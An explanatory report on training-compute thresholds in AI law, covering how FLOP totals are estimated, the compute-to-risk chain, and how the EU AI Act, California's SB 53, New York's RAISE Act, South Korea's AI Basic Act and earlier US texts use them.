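# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation, and how national-security reasoning might adjust them

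## What training compute is and why laws count it

A training-compute threshold is a total number of arithmetic operations set in law. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, its developer must meet extra requirements, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10^26.

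Governments count the operations used to train a model as a stand-in for what it can do, because the count is available earlier than evidence of the model's abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn of these abilities only after the developer has trained the model, or even released it.

### Counting operations

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure, called an architecture. To train a model, developers repeatedly run data through it and adjust the parameters so that the output comes closer to the right answer. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute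 is the total number of these operations used in training, and 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion of them.

Chip makers rate a chip by its speed in operations per second, written FLOP/s, whereas training compute is a total number of operations, written FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's rating is then the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, which could be 53,000 chips running for one week or 5,300 chips running for ten. In practice, chips run below their rated speed, so the job takes longer, but the total number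 of operations stays the same.

### The two stages of training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use.

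Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise the rest, based on either people's judgments or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. Responding to users' requests with the finished model takes further computation, known as inference, which is not part of training compute.

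Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning at the time usually took around 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Their recommendation looks less safe now. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models consume, found that reinforcement learning was the most resource-intensive part of post-training for models that reason at length before answering, and projects that its share of compute will keep growing. Regulators and researchers still disagree about which operations to count.

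### A rule of thumb

For pretraining, anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate the count:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those N is the number in use.)

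Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, so that N = 4 × 10^11 and D = 1.5 × 10^13:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold and below 10^26 FLOP. The training run would take about 190,000 chip-weeks at full speed on the A100s from the earlier example. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, figures that the essay *scaling laws as governance clocks* repeats. The same formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, less than a hundredth as much.

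The total depends only on the product of N and D, so a developer who halves the size of the model and doubles the data uses the same amount of compute. This is one reason to base a law on compute rather than the number of parameters. The plan for a training run includes both numbers, so the developer can calculate the total before training starts.

### From compute to error, from error to capability, from capability to risk

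The case for counting operations starts from the empirical finding that models predict better as developers put more compute into pretraining. The improvement follows regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws.

They measure prediction by its error, or loss, so lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of one half for "chocolate" gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0.

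In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase lowers it by the same proportion. Their exponent for parameters, about 0.076, implies that a model ten times larger, with data to match, has a loss about 16% lower. These gains are modest for the money but dependable, so developers could plan around them. Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

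But a regulator also needs to know how loss relates to risk. Heim and Koessler reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect and weaker than the one before it.

The link from compute to loss is the firmest of them. It holds for a given training method when there is enough good data. Better methods shift the whole curve, so reaching the same loss takes less compute each year. There is little public evidence on today's frontier models, the most capable in existence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released loss figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that loss had fallen about seven times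 faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that acceleration came from more compute. The chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against FLOP.

The link between loss and capability is less reliable. A model's average error can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum makes steady improvement look sudden. Heim and Koessler answer that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That answer seems right for a regulator, since an attempt to break into a computer network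 either succeeds or fails. The loss curve does not show when such attempts would start to succeed.

Post-training weakens the connection much further. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. More recently, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses all lie between about 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise interprets OpenAI's data as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023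 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Pachocki holds that later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The two positions can be reconciled, because Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. If so, heavy pretraining is still decent evidence that a model is capable, but we can't safely infer from light pretraining that a model isn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses pretraining compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

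The link from capability to risk is the weakest, because so much of the risk depends on things other than the model. Heim and Koessler list whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to do harm and how skilled they are, and how well society copes when something fails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly objects that compute leaves out how companies distribute a model and how widely the economy adopts it. Two identical models carry different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other. Greater capability also lowers some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Although they defend the use of compute in regulation, they call it a "very crude proxy" for risk.

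### Six features that suit a regulator

Compute would not be an obvious choice if the only test were how well it predicts risk. Heim and Koessler, who wrote when US and EU rules already contained compute thresholds, base their case for these thresholds as much on practical matters as on predicting risk. They list six features.

- Compute tracks risk, by way of the chain above. They describe this as the most important of the six and perhaps the most controversial, and they accept that compute would become less useful if scaling laws stopped holding.
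- It is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. The answer is a single number, whereas benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, quickly go out of date.
- It is hard to circumvent. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, so dodging the rule defeats the purpose of training. It might be much easier to make a model do badly on one particular benchmark. Better algorithms do reduce the compute that a given capability needs, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress and not as evasion. (For the regulator the distinction is small comfort, as the model ends up under the line either way.) Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more awkward case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers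 have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.
- It is known before deployment, and developers can estimate it before training. Large runs are expensive enough that companies plan them closely anyway. A rule can therefore apply while training is still under way, for instance by requiring strong security against theft of the model.
- Outsiders can verify it. A company that rents out data centres can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or architecture.
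- It tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, which would make the 3.6 × 10^25 model above a $25 million project. They assumed a cheap rental price for chips and left out salaries and all computing beyond the final pretraining run, so real budgets are larger. The ordering is what counts for a regulator: a high threshold leaves university groups and small firms alone.

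The fifth feature is so far largely unused. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared the rules of three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking. But compute is physically well suited to checking. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares large-scale computing to uranium enrichment, and notes that it is detectable, that suppliers can deny it to particular buyers, and that few companies make the chips. Training data and algorithms have none of these properties.

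Timing and cost are probably the strongest of the six. Direct capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a regulator cannot afford to run them on every existing model.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. It should not decide which safeguards those models need. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results, compared with capability thresholds, would then determine what else the developer must do.

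Training compute is a crude measure of risk, but it can justify a light, provisional duty such as sending a notification. A burdensome or final duty, such as a bar on release, needs a measure closer to the actual risk. Heim and Koessler still allow some precautions to depend on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if the evaluation shows they are unnecessary.

Other fields of regulation already use simple measures to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies it thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. Having that many users makes a platform worth examining but doesn't prove that it causes harm.

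This limited role for compute thresholds is widely accepted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using training compute alone. Heim and Koessler add that most rules about AI should not depend on compute. For example, a hiring tool can discriminate and a model can infringe copyright even if they were trained with little compute.

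A filter can still miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The second stage then never happens, because the regulator has no prompt to examine the model. This is a much more serious mistake than flagging a harmless model, whose developer loses some time and money on paperwork and tests. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other regulation to catch them. How much that gap matters depends on where legislators set the threshold and whether it remains appropriate as training methods improve.

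## Laws that use a compute threshold and what crossing it triggers

As of December 2026, three laws in force use a training-compute threshold to identify the most powerful AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All four set the threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but the consequences of crossing it differ considerably. Two earlier American texts, one since revoked and one that never became law, also used 10^26.

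### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from every company training, or intending to train, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a broadly capable model that people could use for seriously dangerous purposes. Commerce was supposed to write the technical definition. Until it did, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

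A company above the threshold had to describe its training activities and how it protected them, state who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster at that minimum takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

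The order gave companies no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold was harmless. They had little need for one, because the order required them to report information to the government but not to meet a safety standard or delay a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

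### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a far more demanding bill in 2024. SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was the stricter of the two, and $100 million buys more operations as chips get cheaper. For a company that fine-tuned a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

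Before training began, developers would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The bill gave developers no way to contest being covered.

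Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and objected to the threshold itself in his veto message. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. His objection to a compute threshold seems to have mattered less to Newsom once the duties were lighter.

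### The EU AI Act: two lines

Two compute figures matter under the AI Act. The lower one helps to decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The Act defines such a model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but a small company might struggle to apply that definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

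The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is typical of the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6ND rule of thumb, it corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens for a model of that size. GPT-3 used about three times as much compute. The figure is only indicative. A model trained with less compute is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

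The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

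The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators, but as of the July 2026 consolidation, compute is still the only measure with a numerical threshold.

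The EU rule combines a relative standard, the capabilities of the "most advanced" models, with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A model can therefore be trained with well over 10^25 FLOP and still be far from the frontier. The procedure for contesting the presumption exists for such cases.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

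Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it is trained, and no other law in force makes as much use of the predictability of compute. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total during training.

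With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 9 × 10^25.

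A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. That seems right, since the duties are supposed to produce safeguards, and a company exempted because of its safeguards would then be free to drop them.

Filing an argument does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. A provider that never notifies the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway.

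### Designation below the line

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, which the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as a body of 60 independent experts.

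The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the results of benchmarks and evaluations. The European Commission also mentions scalability and access to tools. Another criterion is the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

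How well this works depends on whether the Commission finds out about such models. A provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify it. The lower threshold helps because technical documentation for a general-purpose model must record the computing resources used. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can demand that documentation, but it has to know which company to ask. Open-source developers below the higher threshold may not have to produce the documentation, but outsiders can at least test their models directly.

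### What systemic risk entails

*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether these stem from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
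- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The open-source exemptions do not apply to this class. The Act describes these duties in little detail. Most of the companies concerned have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out specific measures. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

These duties are ongoing. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it expects the provider to keep assessing risks through later training, release and use.

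### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers, and it keeps the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

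The AI Office soon used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where the EU was affected. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their compute and test results.

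The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. It took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act, but companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

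### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A company can become a frontier developer partway through a training run if it intends the run to exceed the threshold.

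The law then divides these developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 had based its financial test on the cost of training the model. Under SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few sales can train an enormous model and stay in the lighter tier.

The lighter tier has two main duties. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

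Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do if so. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must summarise their assessments of such risks in their transparency reports. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

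This roughly matches Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, except that the company sets its own capability thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, hides an incident or publishes something false, but not for setting the thresholds too high. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so there is little to enforce the duties of smaller ones.

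No provision lets a developer exempt a model above the compute threshold by showing that it is harmless, or lets the state regulate a dangerous model below the threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York ended up with nearly the same law after a longer process. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. SB 1047 used the same two tests. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

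The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. They removed the cost test, so the threshold is now 10^26 operations alone. The $500 million revenue test determines which developers owe the heavier duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, notes that the Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a Californian company can't avoid the Act by staying out of the state if its model is available there.

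Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* summarizes the duties under New York's law as filing disclosures, publishing risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents, with the most significant duties falling on large frontier developers. The law differs from California's in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and the Department of Financial Services, which usually supervises banks and insurers, can write and enforce further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation. As in California, a developer cannot rebut the classification.

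The federal government may contest both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

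### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP.

The decree adds two conditions to the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a system must meet all three. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and its risks must be able to broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, officials said that no Korean model met the test.

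An operator whose system does meet it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea. It has no formal rebuttal like the European one, though an operator can dispute that the second or third condition applies. The fine for ignoring a corrective order is small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

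### A report, a presumption and a definition

| Law | Line (operations) | Further test | Effect of crossing | Way to contest it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Duty to report | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Safety duties, some before training | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk | Evidence to the Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
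| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Developer comes under the law | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Developer comes under the law | None | Takes effect January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology; broad and serious risk | Safety duties, if the other tests are met | Dispute the other tests | In force since January 2026 |

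A badly placed threshold matters less for a reporting duty than for the other requirements, because wrongly including a model does little harm. A reporting duty therefore suited the executive order, whose drafters chose a provisional threshold and expected the Commerce Department to replace it.

The EU's presumption can support heavier duties on the same crude evidence because a company can rebut it for a weak model, and the Commission can designate a strong model that falls below the threshold. Of all these laws, the EU's comes closest to meeting Heim and Koessler's condition that developers can drop precautions that prove unnecessary. But the Commission has to judge whether a model is among the most advanced in the world, mostly on evidence from the company, so a provider planning a run at 2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure what it will decide.

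California and New York use the compute threshold as a definition, so a provider can tell whether the law applies by calculating its training compute. Neither law has a way to correct the result if the threshold classifies a model wrongly. That is tolerable when a law mostly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents. It would have mattered much more under SB 1047, which would have banned risky releases of models above a similarly fixed threshold.

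South Korea's decree uses compute mainly to exempt systems. A system trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is free of these duties however dangerous it is, and a system above that threshold is subject to them only if it also meets two vaguer conditions. This is the wrong design for a filter whose worst failure is missing a dangerous model.

### One model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company with €200 million in annual turnover plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company intends to sell access to the model in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

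In Europe the planned model is over both lines, by a factor of 500 and a factor of five. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making its estimate, which should be before pretraining begins. It can attach forecasts showing that the model will lag behind the best, but at five times the threshold it has a hard case to make, and it owes the Article 55 duties while the Commission decides. If it ignores them it risks a fine of up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €6 million. (The percentage becomes the higher figure at a turnover of €500 million.)

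In California, the same model is at half the compute threshold. The company is therefore not a frontier developer under SB 53 and does not have to publish a transparency report or report incidents. New York's law will treat it the same way from January. In South Korea, the model does not meet the first of the three conditions, so the safety duties of Article 32 do not apply. No US federal law sets a compute threshold, although a 2026 federal draft would set one at 10^25.

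If the company trains a larger model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, California requires a transparency report and incident reports, but no frontier AI framework, because the company's revenue is under $500 million. The company's duties in South Korea depend on how the ministry there applies the other two conditions. In Europe, the larger model is in the same legal class as the earlier one.

If the model still used 5 × 10^25 FLOP but its developer had $50 billion in revenue and hundreds of millions of users, the maximum European fine would rise to about $1.5 billion. The model would still not be a frontier model in California, because SB 53's revenue test applies only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold.

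## Which operations count, and how the total is checked

A company that calculates its model's training compute as 9 × 10^24 FLOP has far lighter duties in Europe than one that calculates 1.1 × 10^25, so the method of calculation matters. There is no standard method, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series of reports for the European Commission. A company has to decide which operations to include and how to estimate them, either from the model's design, using the 6ND formula, or from the chips it used.

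### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Take 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and assume 40% utilisation:

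16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that rate, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. The cluster passes the European threshold after 18 days and would need about 181 days to pass the Californian one.

Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. If the company assumed 20% when the chips achieved 40%, it would report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, half the true figure. The company could also use the wrong peak speed. A chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the company must use the speed for the format it trained in. The European Commission counts operations in every format equally. That seems fair, since Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations in different formats differ only marginally in capability.

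Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that companies report both and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission is more lenient, allowing a provider to use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. A model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold even with that margin, but a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could in good faith have used 1.17 × 10^25.

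### What goes into the total

The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models below the systemic-risk class, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

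| Operations | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own post-training | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training models that are then merged | Counted | Not mentioned |
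| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Modification by another company | Separate one-third rule | Unclear |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. Under the EU rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out, because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it, but the Act's recital includes synthetic data generation in the total. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could therefore lower its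 total by publishing its data, though its competitors would then have the data too.

Failed experiments are excluded on the reasoning that they inform the researchers but do not train the final model. The declared total can therefore be much smaller than the amount of compute the company used to develop the model.

It is harder to decide how to count compute when a developer merges models. Erben and colleagues give the example of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that are combined into one. They would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because merging adds little new capability, but they acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the training of all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. That overstates what the merged model can do, but a provider can contest the classification, whereas a regulator may never hear of a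 model whose total is too low.

### The dispute over post-training

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons in 2024 for counting only pretraining. Scaling laws described performance as a function of pretraining compute, so nobody had an empirical basis for adding other kinds of compute. Fine-tuning was usually around 1% of pretraining and would hardly change the total. Measuring it was also impractical, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times.

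A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommended including all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, still about 1% of pretraining. But post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They write that they would probably not have anticipated this a year earlier.

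Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce attempts before they can be rewarded. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move only about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

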